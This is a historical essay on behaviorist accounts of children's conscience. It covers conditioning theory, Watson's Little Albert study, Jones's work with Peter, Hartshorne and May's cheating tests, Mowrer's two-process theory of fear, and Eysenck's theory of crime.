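# The rise and fall of behaviorist accounts of children's moral development

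## What a conditioning theory of conscience has to explain

Behaviorism is the view that psychology should explain behavior by its observable causes, chiefly conditioning, which is learning from the pairing of events and from the consequences of actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, it was immensely popular from about the 1920s until the cognitive sciences began to mature around 1960. Many American psychologists of those decades held that a child acquires a conscience much as a dog learns to keep off the sofa, through rewards, punishments and learned fear. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, and after him the American Lawrence Kohlberg, argued that children construct moral understanding for themselves in an ordered series of stages. By the 1970s the conditioning account had lost most of its supporters among people who study children.

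Much of the evidence on both sides comes from leaving a child alone with something forbidden. Herbert, Kim and Kochanska (2025), in *Children’s representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control*, used a current version with four-and-a-half-year-olds in the American Midwest. A parent puts attractive objects on a low shelf and tells the child not to touch them. The child then spends eight minutes alone, and coders review the recording in five-second intervals and note each touch. If a boy stares at a toy truck on the shelf for the whole eight minutes without touching it, a theory of conscience has to explain why.

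### Conduct, guilt and judgment

*Moral Development*, Kohlberg's encyclopedia article from the late 1960s, separates three things that psychologists have called morality in a child like this. The first is conduct, meaning whether the boy keeps the rule when he could probably break it without anyone finding out. Psychologists call this resistance to temptation, and the shelf test measures it. The second is guilt, meaning the remorse, self-criticism and anxiety that follow a breach. The third is judgment, the capacity to tell right from wrong by a standard and to justify that standard to oneself and others.

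Guilt is hard to measure because somebody has to do something wrong first. Ioannou, Ebisch and colleagues (2013), in *The Autonomic Signature of Guilt in Children*, addressed this with the "mishap paradigm", in which a child is led to believe that he has broken something belonging to the experimenter. They used an infrared camera to record the facial temperature of fifteen three-year-olds during the mishap. Other researchers use questionnaires, which tend to measure conduct and guilt together. The questionnaire in *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* covers how a child behaves when the caregiver is away, whether he confesses, whether he tries to repair the damage, and whether he is bothered when other children break rules.

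Conduct, guilt and moral judgment need separate explanations because they often don't rise and fall together. Kohlberg reports that people who call cheating very bad cheat in experiments as often as people who take a milder view of it. He suspected that the wish to make a good appearance led people both to cheat and to condemn cheating. Guilt scores from projective tests, in which a child reveals his feelings indirectly through stories or pictures, also had not consistently predicted which children would resist temptation. So a psychologist who has explained why the boy leaves the truck alone may still be unable to explain why he would feel bad about taking it, or why he thinks taking it is wrong. Learning theorists worked mostly on conduct and guilt, while Piaget and Kohlberg started from judgment, which is one reason the two camps so often talked past each other.

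### Conditioning, with the truck as the example

In classical conditioning, a neutral stimulus repeatedly comes just before one that already provokes a response, until the neutral stimulus provokes a similar response by itself. A slap on the hand makes the boy flinch without any training. If his mother slaps his hand whenever he reaches for the truck, the sight of the truck may start to make him flinch too. B. F. Skinner, the most prominent behaviorist, used "No, no!" to show that words can work the same way in his 1953 textbook *Science and Human Behavior* (put online by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). If a parent consistently punishes whatever a child does after hearing those words, the words alone will come to arouse the emotional state that went with the punishment, which interferes with whatever the child was about to do.

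Operant conditioning works through consequences. If a hungry rat presses a lever while a light is on and gets food, it then presses more often when it is hungry and the light is on. The food is a reinforcement, a consequence that makes the act before it more frequent. The light is a discriminative stimulus, a sign of when the act will be reinforced. The boy's case has the same parts. The fun of playing with the truck reinforces grabbing it, without anyone having to arrange a reward, so a mother who wants him to leave it alone is working against that reinforcement.

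In a passage reproduced as *Empirical Law from Science and Human Behavior*, Skinner allowed only one way to find out whether an event is reinforcing: count how often a creature does something, make the event depend on its doing so, and see whether the count changes. He denied that this was circular, arguing that sorting events by their effects is ordinary empirical work. In his view, it would be circular only if someone went on to claim that candy strengthens an act *because* it is reinforcing. This definition makes families harder to study, because a parent's intentions don't determine what reinforces a child's behavior. If a child gets little attention, a scolding may be what keeps him grabbing the truck, so an observer can't measure reinforcement in a household just by counting smiles and scoldings.

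Reinforcement can be positive or negative. In negative reinforcement, something unpleasant stops after an act and the act becomes more frequent, although the term sounds like a name for punishment. Macmillan's *Skinner's Experiments*, a textbook chapter, calls it psychology's most misunderstood concept and illustrates it with parents who let a crying baby into their bed. The crying stops, which negatively reinforces the parents' giving in, while the parents positively reinforce the crying.

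| What follows the act | Technical term | With the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Something pleasant arrives and the act becomes more frequent | Positive reinforcement | He leaves the truck alone, his mother praises him, and he leaves it alone more often |
| Something unpleasant stops and the act becomes more frequent | Negative reinforcement | He draws back his hand, his mother stops frowning, and he draws back sooner next time |
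| Something unpleasant arrives | Punishment | He touches the truck and she slaps his hand |
| Something pleasant goes away | Punishment | He touches the truck and she cancels dessert |

The two punishment rows mention no effect on the act because Skinner defined punishment by what happens to the child and left whether the act becomes rarer as a question for experiment. He accepted "rewards" as a lay term for both kinds of reinforcer. But people ordinarily reward a person for merit, whereas reinforcement strengthens a particular act, whether or not the person deserves it. Punishment in Skinner's sense also doesn't require a punisher. He describes a salesman who rang a doorbell just as gas had leaked into the kitchen. The spark set off an explosion that blew out the back of the house, and Skinner counts any effect the explosion had on the man's later ringing of doorbells as an effect of punishment.

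Extinction is the fading of a learned response once the events that produced it stop. The rat stops pressing when food no longer comes, and the boy stops flinching if he sees the truck often enough without being slapped. Generalization is the spread of a response to stimuli that resemble the original one, so a boy who has learned to fear touching the truck also hesitates over a toy crane. A conditioning account of conscience depends heavily on generalization, because no parent can punish every wrong a child might commit.

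The animal evidence on that point was not encouraging. Richard Solomon, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed it in *Punishment* (1964). Neal Miller and his collaborators had trained rats to run down an alley for food and then stopped them with electric shock. The rats ran again when placed in a similar alley. Their approach to food had carried over to the new place better than their avoidance of shock. For the boy, that would mean wanting the crane more than fearing it. Solomon thought the procedure had biased the result, because the rats had practiced a long run toward food and no equally long run away from shock. He expected the difference to vanish in a fairer test, which had been proposed but not yet run when he wrote.

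### Three kinds of behaviorism

Everything so far was common property. Behaviorists disagreed about whether an explanation of the boy's restraint may mention anything going on inside him.

John B. Watson's *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It* (1913) called on psychologists to stop using terms such as "consciousness", "mental states" and "mind", and to aim at predicting and controlling behavior. He objected largely to introspection as a method. When a physicist cannot reproduce a result, he wrote, colleagues look for a fault in the apparatus, but when a psychologist could not reproduce an introspective finding, colleagues blamed his training as an observer. Watson also recognized no dividing line between humans and other animals, so methods that worked on rats and seabirds ought to work on children. On these terms, psychology can treat a child's guilt only as something another person could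 record, such as a flushed face or a hand that stops while reaching for something forbidden.

The stimulus-response theorists, led by Clark Hull and his students, were more willing to accept causes that nobody can observe. They explained conduct by learned links between stimuli and responses, and they thought that a link grows stronger when it reduces a drive such as hunger or fear. The theorist infers the drive from what has happened to the animal and what the animal then does. O. Hobart Mowrer, whom Solomon quotes at length, explained punishment this way. Fear becomes attached to the sensations of performing the punished act, and whatever gets rid of the fear is reinforced. The boy starts to reach, reaching frightens him, and pulling back brings relief. Mowrer's explanation depends on fear, but James Dinsmoor, who also reasoned in terms of stimulus and response, gave nearly the same sequence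 without it, writing only that the cues for the act become aversive.

Skinner, whose position is the one most often misunderstood, accepted that thoughts and feelings exist. He counted them as behavior that takes place inside the skin, and he supposed that conditioning shapes them as it shapes all other behavior. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he rejected their use as ultimate explanations, since a thought is itself behavior that needs explaining. Skinner applied this to anxiety and wrote that "the middle term is of no functional significance". Where Mowrer would say that the boy draws back because he is afraid, Skinner would say that a history of slaps produced both the racing pulse and the withdrawn hand, and that a parent or therapist who wants a different result has to change the circumstances.

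### Why internalization is the hard case

The conditioning theories all have trouble explaining why the boy behaves when he is left alone for eight minutes. Kohlberg defines internalization as learning to conform to rules in situations that tempt a person to break them and that lack surveillance and sanctions. By this definition, the boy has not internalized the rule if he behaves because he thinks his mother is watching. But conditioning is learning from events, so the learning should fade when the events stop.

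Skinner saw this more clearly than most of his critics. He reasoned that if punishment subtracts responses as reinforcement adds them, an animal with fifty reinforced responses and twenty-five punished ones should behave like an animal with only twenty-five reinforced ones. In one experiment, rats whose lever no longer delivered food were slapped on the paw for their first few presses. They pressed less while the slaps continued, but the rate then climbed again until "all responses came out", so punishment had delayed the pressing without reducing the total. Skinner concluded that an animal that keeps avoiding punishment gradually loses its aversion to the punished behavior, and the behavior returns. This is close to a paradox when applied to the boy, because the better he behaves, the less often he gets the slaps that keep him behaving, and his good behavior should therefore fade.

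Discrimination learning adds to the difficulty for a conditioning theory. A rat learns to press a lever only when a light is on, and a boy whose mother punishes only what she sees can easily learn to behave only when she is present. Solomon mentions that dogs become extremely reliable about not urinating indoors, provided that nobody punishes them for doing it outdoors. The mother's presence is to the boy what being indoors is to the dog. Simple conditioning explains very well why a child behaves until his mother leaves, but it has much more trouble explaining why a child continues to behave after she has gone.

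Each kind of behaviorism offers a partial explanation, but each again has trouble with extinction. Watson would explain the boy's restraint by habits and conditioned emotional reactions, which need renewing. The stimulus-response theorists would explain it by a fear cued by his own reaching, which he can feel even when his mother is absent. But fear extinguishes too, and Solomon himself predicted that a rat shocked for pressing a lever would soon go back to pressing if fear were all that held it back. Skinner can count the thought "she said no" as part of what the boy does, but then he needs some reinforcement to explain why the boy keeps thinking it.

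Solomon called the belief that punishment fails to change behavior in the long run a "legend", and pointed out that the outcome depends on how strong the punishment is and what alternatives the animal has. As experimenters raised the shock from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes, its effect went from rousing the animal, to suppressing the behavior temporarily, to suppressing it completely with no observed recovery. The effects of mild punishment could also last if the animal had another, rewarded way to get what it wanted. In preliminary work, researchers in his laboratory swatted puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. Puppies later given only horsemeat starved rather than touch it. Solomon thought that such training could produce "a highly reliable dog or child". He had some evidence for the claim about dogs, but most of the experiments he reviewed used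 animals, and he offered no way to relate the intensity of a shock to the severity of a scolding.

Trained self-restraint may not be enough to show that an animal has a conscience. Kohlberg, who came to doubt that internalization was the right thing to study, observed that nobody finds it useful to speak of the morality of a dog or a rat, although trainers have taught both to "resist temptation". We assume that cues in the situation make the animal anxious, rather than crediting it with regard for a rule. A conditioned response spreads to whatever resembles the original training, but a rule like "don't take what isn't yours" applies to things as different as trucks, coins and answers copied from a neighbor's exam. A conditioning theory therefore has to explain why children keep following a rule without sanctions and why they apply it to cases that have only the rule in common.

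Shard theory, a 2022 account of how reinforcement builds values in people and machine-learning systems, returns to the idea that past reinforcement can keep influencing decisions when no reward is in view. Later sections cover whether it repeats the behaviorists' errors or answers the objections that defeated them.

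## Watson's conditioned emotions and the first tests of children's honesty, 1913 to 1930

Watson's 1913 manifesto told psychologists which topics to abandon but said little about how a child comes to fear or love anything in particular. *Whatever Happened to Little Albert?*, Harris's 1979 history of Watson's most famous experiment, dates Watson's interest in conditioning to late 1914, when he read a French edition of a book by the Russian neurologist Vladimir Bekhterev. The following year he made conditioned responses a key part of his presidential address to the American Psychological Association.

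By 1917 Watson and J. J. B. Morgan had worked out a theory of emotion. They proposed that babies are born with fear, rage and love. A loud noise sets off fear, holding a baby's arms down sets off rage, and stroking or rocking sets off love. Adults react emotionally to many more things, such as snakes, flags and dentists, and Watson thought conditioning explained the difference. On this theory, morality needs no separate explanation. A child who shrinks from stealing has learned to fear it through experience, as he might have learned to fear dogs.

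### Albert and the white rat

In *Conditioned Emotional Reactions* (1920), Watson and Rosalie Rayner, his graduate assistant at Johns Hopkins University, conceded that Watson and Morgan had proposed all this "without adequate experimental evidence", and set out to supply some. They studied one infant, Albert B., whose mother worked as a wet nurse in a children's hospital on the campus. They chose him partly because he was "stolid and unemotional" and they thought the experiment would do him relatively little harm.

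When Albert was about nine months old, the experimenters showed him a white rat, a rabbit, a dog, a monkey, masks, cotton wool and burning newspapers. He mostly tried to handle them, and nothing frightened him. Then one experimenter stood behind him and hit a steel bar with a hammer. Albert started at the first blow, his lips trembled at the second, and at the third he burst out crying. The experimenters also jerked the blanket he was lying on, because Watson counted sudden loss of support as the other natural cause of fear. Albert didn't mind, which they attributed to his age.

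The training began two months later. One experimenter took the rat out of a basket, and just as Albert touched it, the other struck the bar behind his head. After two pairings they stopped for a week to avoid upsetting him too much, and then gave him five more. Between tests they handed him his wooden blocks. If he played with the blocks as usual, they could rule out a general fear of the laboratory.

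| Albert's age | Pairings with the noise | Reaction to the rat alone | Reaction to other things |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months 3 days | Rat, twice | No test after the pairings | None tested after the pairings |
| 11 months 10 days | Rat, five times | Hesitated at first; after the last pairing cried and crawled away fast | Played with the blocks |
| 11 months 15 days | None | Whimpered, later crawled away | Cried at the rabbit, the dog and a sealskin coat; pulled his hand off cotton wool; "negative" to Watson's hair and a Santa Claus mask |
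| 11 months 20 days, usual room | Rat, rabbit and dog, once each | Leaned or crawled away without crying, once cooing as he went | Whimpered at the rabbit and the dog |
| Same day, large lecture room | Rat, once | At first only held his hands away; after the new pairing withdrew and whimpered | Slight fear of the rabbit at first, stronger later; cried at the dog |
| 12 months 21 days | None | Let it approach; fretted and covered his eyes when it climbed on him | Cried at the mask, the coat, the rabbit and the dog, but also reached out and handled the rabbit's ear |

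The seven pairings of the rat with a loud noise changed how Albert reacted to the rat. On the second day of training, he went from reaching for it tentatively to scrambling away so quickly that the experimenters barely caught him at the edge of the table. Five days later the reaction persisted and had apparently spread to several other furry things.

The later results are harder to interpret. Ten days after the training, Albert's reaction to the rat was much weaker, and the experimenters struck the bar again to "freshen up" the response. They also paired the noise with the rabbit and the dog. Albert's fear of those animals had been their evidence that the fear transferred from the rat, but any later fear of them could have come from direct training. In the lecture room, the dog, which had been silent until then, barked three times about six inches from Albert's face and startled him and the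 adults. At the last session, Albert sucked his thumb whenever he was upset, and nothing scared him while the thumb was in his mouth. The experimenters had to keep pulling it out to get the reaction they were filming.

Watson and Rayner concluded that conditioned fears last for more than a month with some loss of intensity, which fairly describes what they saw. They added their view that such fears "persist and modify personality throughout life", but the experiment does not show this. A response that needed refreshing within ten days is weak support for a lifelong one, and if conscience consists of such responses, parents would have to keep refreshing them. Watson and Rayner partly admitted the problem in the next paragraph, where they called their belief that these fears would persist indefinitely at home "possibly not very well grounded".

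Harris found little sign in the record of a phobia, or even of consistent fear. He also thought the tests of transfer were inadequate. Albert stayed calm only with the blocks, a familiar toy, and with the hair of two observers, one of whom may have been his mother. The tests therefore included no unfamiliar, non-furry object that could show where the fear stopped. Harris classed the study among "interesting but uninterpretable results".

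One of his footnotes matters more for a theory of conscience than the argument about phobias. On the first two trials, the noise came when Albert touched the rat, so it punished touching. On at least four others, it came regardless of what he did, so it signaled that the rat itself was bad. The boy from the shelf test needs the first kind of lesson, because a mother who wants him to leave a truck alone doesn't want him to be afraid of trucks. The Albert experiment can't show which procedure made Albert crawl away because it mixed the two.

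Other researchers had trouble getting the effect. Harris describes how Elsie Bregman tried in 1934 to make 15 infants afraid of wooden and cloth objects by pairing them with a disagreeable noise, and failed with every one. Horace English had tried a wooden duck a few years earlier and got one "worried look" in more than fifty trials, because his noise didn't frighten the child. In 1930 Harold Jones did produce a lasting conditioned response in an infant, using a mild electric current instead of a noise and measuring the change in the skin's electrical activity. So infants could be conditioned, but it was doubtful that this was easy or worked with almost anything. A conditioning theory of morals depends heavily on both, because the things parents forbid have so little in common.

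These weaknesses did little to limit the study's influence. Watson was the founding editor of the journal that published it, and Beck, Levinson and Irons, in *Finding Little Albert*, found no document indicating that anyone had reviewed it. When Watson retold the story in 1921, he left out the direct training with the rabbit and the dog, which made Albert's later fear of them look like pure generalization. According to Harris, textbook writers added a cat, a teddy bear, a white furry glove and an aunt who wore fur to the story. Several also wrote that Watson cured the boy. In fact, Albert left the hospital on the day of the last test, and Watson and Rayner had known the date a month ahead.

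### Peter and the white rabbit

They did list four cures they would have liked to try, including giving Albert candy just as the animal appeared. Mary Cover Jones used this idea on Peter, a boy who was afraid of a white rabbit, in work that Watson supervised after he had left Johns Hopkins. According to Feminist Voices' *Mary Cover Jones*, she tried several procedures, and the most successful was to serve Peter his favorite food while the rabbit was in the room and bring the animal a little closer each time. Eventually Peter could touch it without fear.

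Jones (1924) reported in *A Laboratory Study of Fear* that she chose Peter from among a number of children partly because his progress was so marked that the details were easy to observe. His case therefore illustrates the method well but is a poor guide to how often it works. In *The Elimination of Children's Fears*, Jones (1924) noted that she had herself demonstrated the conditioning of fear in children from one to four years old, which makes it look less like a peculiarity of one baby.

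Peter's cure is awkward for the theory that conscience is made of fear. Jones removed Peter's fear by pairing the thing he was afraid of with something he enjoyed. A boy who enjoys playing with a forbidden truck while his mother is out gets much the same treatment, so his fear of taking the truck should weaken each time he does it.

### From the laboratory to the nursery

Johns Hopkins dismissed Watson in 1920 after his affair with Rayner led to a public divorce trial, and he began writing about psychology for magazines. He now had less access to infants, but his claims for conditioning became more ambitious. In *Behaviorism* (1924) he made his well-known offer to take any healthy infant at random and train him to be any type of specialist he might select, from doctor and lawyer to "beggar-man and thief". The inclusion of "thief" implied that honesty, too, depended on training. "I am going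 beyond my facts and I admit it," he added, and pointed out that believers in heredity had been doing so for thousands of years. This was a reasonable debating point, but a less reasonable basis for telling people how to raise their children.

In *Psychological Care of Infant and Child* (1928), Watson advised parents to treat children as young adults. He told them never to hug or kiss their children or let them sit on a lap. If they had to kiss a child, they should do it once, on the forehead at bedtime, and in the morning they should shake hands. The book sold 100,000 copies within months, according to Hektoen International (2023).

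The advice, cold as it sounds, follows from the theory. In a footnote to the Albert paper, Watson and Rayner listed the natural stimuli for love as stroking the skin, patting, rocking and picking up. In this account, a mother who cuddles her son conditions his love as the hammer conditioned Albert's fear, and whatever is around at the time, mostly the mother herself, comes to trigger it. Watson believed that much later trouble started this way. Skinner wrote that Watson thought he saw "the seeds of many behavior problems" in early home experiences, in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 45* (2024).

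Very little of this rested on data. Watson could draw on his tests of infants' inborn reactions, a few months with Albert, and Jones's work. Neither the Albert study nor Peter's case compared children who got more affection with children who got less, or followed anyone long enough to see what sort of person he became. Even the 1928 book's account of Albert was unreliable. Harris found that it begins with the pairing of the noise and the rabbit, which leads readers to think Albert's fear of the rat generalized from the rabbit, when the training had started with the rat.

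Mills (1998), in *Control*, a history of behavioral psychology, helps explain how Watson, a careful experimenter on animals, could do this. Most behaviorists of the 1920s believed that their doctrine applied directly to human beings and that research should have social uses, and they judged a theory by whether it helped them predict and control behavior. Mills also notes the large gap between their simple theories and the complicated things they hoped to explain. Watson made confident claims despite that gap. According to Skinner, Watson later publicly regretted his own book.

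### Eleven thousand chances to cheat

While Watson was advising mothers, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May of Columbia University's Teachers College were measuring how children behave when they have a chance to do wrong, which Watson had not done. They directed the Character Education Inquiry, which published three volumes between 1928 and 1930. The first, *Studies in Deceit*, covered roughly 11,000 schoolchildren, most of them between eight and sixteen. Hartshorne and May's work produced the first large body of evidence relevant to Watson's theory, though they weren't testing it.

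Their ingenious tests relied on some deception. In one, pupils sat an ordinary school test, and the staff collected the papers and secretly copied the answers. The pupils then got their papers back with a key to mark them, and any changed answer counted as cheating. In another, children had to write numbers inside small scattered circles with their eyes shut, and a score too high to be plausible without looking meant that the child had peeked. Other tests gave children the chance to keep a coin left in a puzzle box, or to exaggerate their results in an athletic contest that they scored themselves.

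Children who changed their answers were only slightly more likely than others to peek or pocket the coin, though a settled trait of honesty should have linked all three. Tests of the same kind in the same classroom agreed fairly well, but different kinds of test correlated at only about 0.2 on average, so one could account for about 4 percent (0.2 squared) of the variation in another. Kohlberg reports in *Moral Development* that the children's scores formed a bell curve around a moderate amount of cheating, with few children at either extreme.

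The risk of being caught made a large difference to how much children cheated. Time's *Cheater Children* described an early trial in which May had tested 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school. When teachers watched so closely that copying was practically impossible, 3 percent of the children still cheated. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, children began to pass notes. In the full Inquiry, cheating also depended on how much effort it took, and children who cheated when the risk was high also cheated when it was low. Kohlberg inferred that the children who didn't cheat were acting "more from caution than honesty".

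The classroom also affected how much children cheated, even when they were unlikely to be caught. Some classes cheated a great deal, while others in the same school, with seemingly the same mix of children, hardly cheated at all. Kohlberg attributed this to the group's approval and example. Moral knowledge mattered much less. Hartshorne and May described separate tests of it in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, and the scores correlated only weakly with conduct. Honesty was also more common among middle-class children, which suggests that at least part of it was a local custom.

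Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is "a function of the situation" rather than an "inner entity", as the philosopher John Doris quotes them in *Character and Consistency*.

### Habits, or no conscience at all

A behaviorist could take the low correlations as support. Conditioning attaches responses to particular circumstances, so a child whose teacher has rewarded honesty in arithmetic should be honest in arithmetic, but there is no reason to expect the same honesty in a party game that looks nothing like it. A collection of separate habits would produce low correlations. "Character" and "conscience" would then be loose terms for the average of those habits, and a behaviorist would advise training honesty in every setting where one wants it.

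But the same results can also be used as evidence against the conditioning account. These children had been through years of scolding, praise and Sunday school, and many cheated as soon as it looked safe. By Kohlberg's definition of internalization, most of them had not internalized the rule against cheating. On this reading, their behavior reflected prudence and the company they kept, not a conscience that conditioning could explain. Kohlberg later used the results to argue that psychologists should study moral judgment instead.

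The two readings make different predictions about how stable a child's behavior should be. If cheating is a learned habit, a child who cheats on self-marked tests in October should still do so in May. Doris accepts this kind of stability. He thinks people may have "local" traits that last over time but are each tied to a narrow type of situation, much as shard theory ties values to the contexts that trained them. If a child is merely responding to the risk and the classmates in front of him, his behavior should change as soon as they do. The classroom differences are consistent with both readings, because a class could have trained its members over months or could simply be influencing them that morning. Moving a few children to another class and retesting them at once would show which reading is right.

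A statistical problem also affects both readings. A single test of honesty, like a single exam question, is a weak measure on its own. If ten tests correlate at 0.2 with one another, a child's total over those ten should correlate with his total over ten similar tests at (10 × 0.2) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 0.71, which is respectable for a personality measure. The same total would correlate with any one new test at only about 0.38. Some children can therefore be reliably more honest than others even though nobody can predict with much confidence what a given child will do in any one situation. Hartshorne and May were also interested in the larger pattern. *Studies in the organization of character* (Hartshorne, Maller and colleagues, 1930) included among its subjects the "inner consistency or self-integration of the individual".

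More than thirty years later, Roger Burton reanalyzed the data in *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963). He set aside the less reliable tests and found a component common to the rest. Children did differ somewhat in general honesty, but far too little to justify returning to the idea that they are either honest or cheats.

Following Burton's analysis, Kohlberg listed the abilities that went with honest behavior across studies: intelligence, steady attention, and a willingness to wait for a larger reward. He thought a child's performance on tasks requiring these abilities predicted his honesty about as well as his honesty in other situations did. If so, the general component of honesty is mostly self-control and foresight. A behaviorist can reply that children learn those through reinforcement too. That may be true, but it differs from Watson's account, in which a boy resists taking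 a truck because he has acquired a fear of doing so, not because he is good at waiting.

Recent research has found evidence on both sides of the question of whether honesty depends on the person or the situation. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalyzed 16 studies of cheating and found that people who scored higher on Honesty-Humility, a personality trait measured by questionnaire, cheated less. The odds ratio was 0.53, so the odds of cheating fell by nearly half with each step up the scale. This link is much stronger than one would expect if honesty depended only on the situation. *Moralometers* (2025) assumes that people differ meaningfully in how they respond to moral issues, and treats doubts about stable moral differences as a view from the field's past.

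Schoolchildren's honesty looks less stable. In *Who Cheats?*, Keller and Kiss (2024) gave Hungarian primary-school pupils two large surveys in different school years, with real incentives to cheat. They found no consistent link between cheating and any of eight characteristics, including grades, cognitive ability, patience, altruism and social status. The lack of a link with patience or ability is hard to reconcile with Kohlberg's list. Cheating also did not persist from one survey to the next, so they suggested that it may be more a spontaneous reaction than a planned decision.

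This result counts against a learned habit as well as a conscience, since either should last through a school year. But two surveys provide only a limited measure of a child. If single tests correlate as weakly as Hartshorne and May's did, cheating would look almost random from one year to the next even among children who differ in honesty. To check whether such differences last, researchers would have to give the same children a battery of tests and repeat it a year later.

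## Conscience as learned anxiety, 1939 to 1969

Watson could explain how a baby comes to fear a rat, but not how the boy left alone with the truck comes to fear his own act of reaching for it, or why he stays afraid after his mother leaves the room. From the late 1930s onward, Clark Hull's students and colleagues at Yale University worked out an explanation and, surprisingly for behaviorists, took much of it from Freud.

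### Freud in Hull's terms

O. Hobart Mowrer came to Yale in 1934 on a fellowship to study learning. According to Fandom's psychology wiki, he had written his doctorate on how pigeons orient themselves in space and had undergone psychoanalysis for depression. At Yale he worked with Neal Miller, John Dollard and Robert Sears, who wanted to combine psychoanalysis with learning theory. Mills's history suggests that this appealed to them because Hull's generation shared Watson's wish for psychology to be useful to society, but thought that advice about people should rest on theories tested in the animal laboratory. Freud had made many claims about people, but very few were in a form that researchers could test on rats.

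Freud described the superego as a part of the mind that forms when a child takes over his parents' authority. It forbids things, as they did, and punishes disobedience with guilt. Stimulus-response theorists could not accept an inner parent as an explanation, but they could look for learned responses that had the same effects.

| Freud's idea | Stimulus-response version | With the truck |
|---|---|---|
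| Anxiety signals danger | Cues that came before pain now provoke fear | The boy tenses as his hand nears the truck |
| The superego forbids | Fear attaches to the first movements of a punished act | He starts to reach, feels afraid and stops |
| The superego punishes with guilt | Fear attaches to the cues that follow the act | He has played with the truck and now feels miserable |
| The mind represses a wish | Dropping a thought reduces fear, which reinforces dropping it | He stops thinking about the truck |
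| The child identifies with a parent | A parent's words and gestures become rewarding because they have accompanied food and comfort | He tells himself "no, no" in his mother's voice |

The rest of the translation depends on its treatment of anxiety. Freud first explained anxiety as sexual energy that had found no outlet, and later as a signal of danger. In 1939, Mowrer put the idea of a signal into Hull's terms. He treated fear as a conditioned response to whatever regularly comes before pain, and also as a drive like hunger, so that anything that reduces it is reinforced. In *The Freudian theories of anxiety*, Mowrer (1941) tried to reconcile Freud's two accounts.

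Miller supported this account with an experiment published in 1948. He shocked rats in a white compartment and let them escape into a black one. Later he turned off the shock and closed the door between the compartments. The rats learned to turn a wheel that opened the door, and when he disconnected the wheel, they learned to press a bar instead. Nothing hurt or fed them at this stage, so Miller concluded that they had learned because escaping relieved their fear. If he was right, a child could go on learning to behave with no parent there to reward or punish him.

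### From the slap to the withdrawn hand

By 1947 Mowrer had divided the learning into two processes. Church (1963), in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, quotes his account, which in the boy's case runs as follows:

1. The boy reaches for the truck. The movement produces sensations that he can perceive, such as the stretch of his arm and the sight of his hand approaching the truck.
2. His mother slaps the hand. After a few repetitions the sensations provoke fear by themselves. This is classical conditioning, and no reward plays any part in it.
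3. Alone in the room, he starts to reach again. In Mowrer's words, the "self-stimulation will arouse fear".
4. He stops. The sensations end, the fear drops, and the relief reinforces stopping. This is operant conditioning.

This is a clever but partial answer to the problem of the absent mother. Her face was also there each time she slapped him, so it should have become frightening too, and he should be bolder when she is away and only his own arm can trigger his fear.

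There was also some doubt about whether fear attaches to the act at all. Church describes an experiment by William Estes, who trained rats to press a lever for food and then shocked some of them about every thirty seconds, but never during a press or just after one. These shocks suppressed pressing as much as shocks for pressing did. The rats seem to have feared the box, much as Albert may have feared the rat rather than touching it. The wider evidence Church reviewed favored Mowrer, since shocks that depended on the act generally suppressed it more than shocks that didn't.

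That result doesn't show that relief from fear is what reinforces an animal for stopping. Church listed three possible reinforcers: an end to the sensations of the act, a drop in fear, or a drop in the expectation of punishment. He called them "currently indistinguishable". The distinction may be a technicality in a rat, but it matters a great deal in a child, because a boy who stops because he expects his mother to find out is acting from prudence rather than conscience.

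More recent research with people casts doubt even on the link between punishing an act and suppressing it. Eder et al. (2017), in *Shocking action*, found that making a shock depend on an action was not enough to suppress the action, and that anticipating the shock could help people start it.

### Keeping the lesson alive

Two-process theory partly answers Skinner's worry that good behavior must fade. When a child draws back from misbehaving, the relief from fear makes him more likely to draw back next time. But once the fear has extinguished, he no longer feels the relief that reinforced his restraint.

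Solomon thought the answer depended on what the animal learns to do instead of the punished act. A rat that lets go of a lever by reflex when shocked has learned no substitute. If the shock continued until the rat huddled in a corner, the rat would learn both a fear and a habit of huddling, and both would have to extinguish before it pressed the lever again. Solomon proposed this experiment but had not yet run it.

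He did have evidence that deliberate movements make better defenses than reflexes. Thirty dogs needed roughly 200 to 600 trials before they reliably lifted a forepaw to avoid a shock. Dogs that could escape to the other side of a two-compartment box consistently avoided shock after 5 to 15 avoidance trials. Rats trained to flex a paw never avoided more than 30 percent of shocks, and each success weakened the response. Rats that ran around a circular maze, however, ran more reliably the more shocks they avoided. College students often failed to learn when they had to twitch a toe, but learned quickly when they had to move a knob.

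This suggests that the boy's flinching from the truck is a poor basis for a conscience. His mother would do better to teach him to turn to his blocks, which he can do on purpose and be relieved to have done.

### Eysenck and the child who conditions badly

Hans Eysenck, a psychologist in London, relied mostly on the first of Mowrer's two processes. His 1964 theory of crime treats conscience as a set of classically conditioned emotional responses. Raine's *Classical conditioning, arousal, and crime* illustrates the theory with a child who steals cookies. After several scoldings, the sight of a cookie, or even the thought of taking one, makes the child uncomfortable. Eysenck added that people differ, partly for genetic reasons, in how easily they form such responses, so two brothers could get the same scoldings and end up with very different consciences. He thought that people with low arousal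 condition poorly and tend to be extraverts, so he expected criminals to be extraverted.

Researchers usually test conditionability by playing a tone just before a loud noise or a shock and measuring how much the tone alone comes to change the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. Raine cites a 1978 review in which 12 of 14 studies found weaker conditioning in psychopaths, criminals or delinquents than in comparison groups. Six later studies all found some deficit. In one of them, psychopathic gamblers could say which tone came before the noise but did not show the usual conditioned reaction to that tone, so knowing the noise was coming was evidently not enough to produce it.

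Studies of children have mostly had similar results. *Expanding contingency learning models of aggression in youth* describes one that followed 200 children from the age of three to eight, in which those who reacted less to the warning tone were more aggressive at eight. In another, with 278 young people, weaker reactions at eighteen were associated with more aggression between ten and eighteen. A study of 340 children found no such link, but the punishment was losing money, which may not frighten a child as a loud noise does. The theory's claim that extraverts are harder to condition than introverts has less support. The Open University's *Evidence for Eysenck’s theory* reports the criticism that there is little evidence for it.

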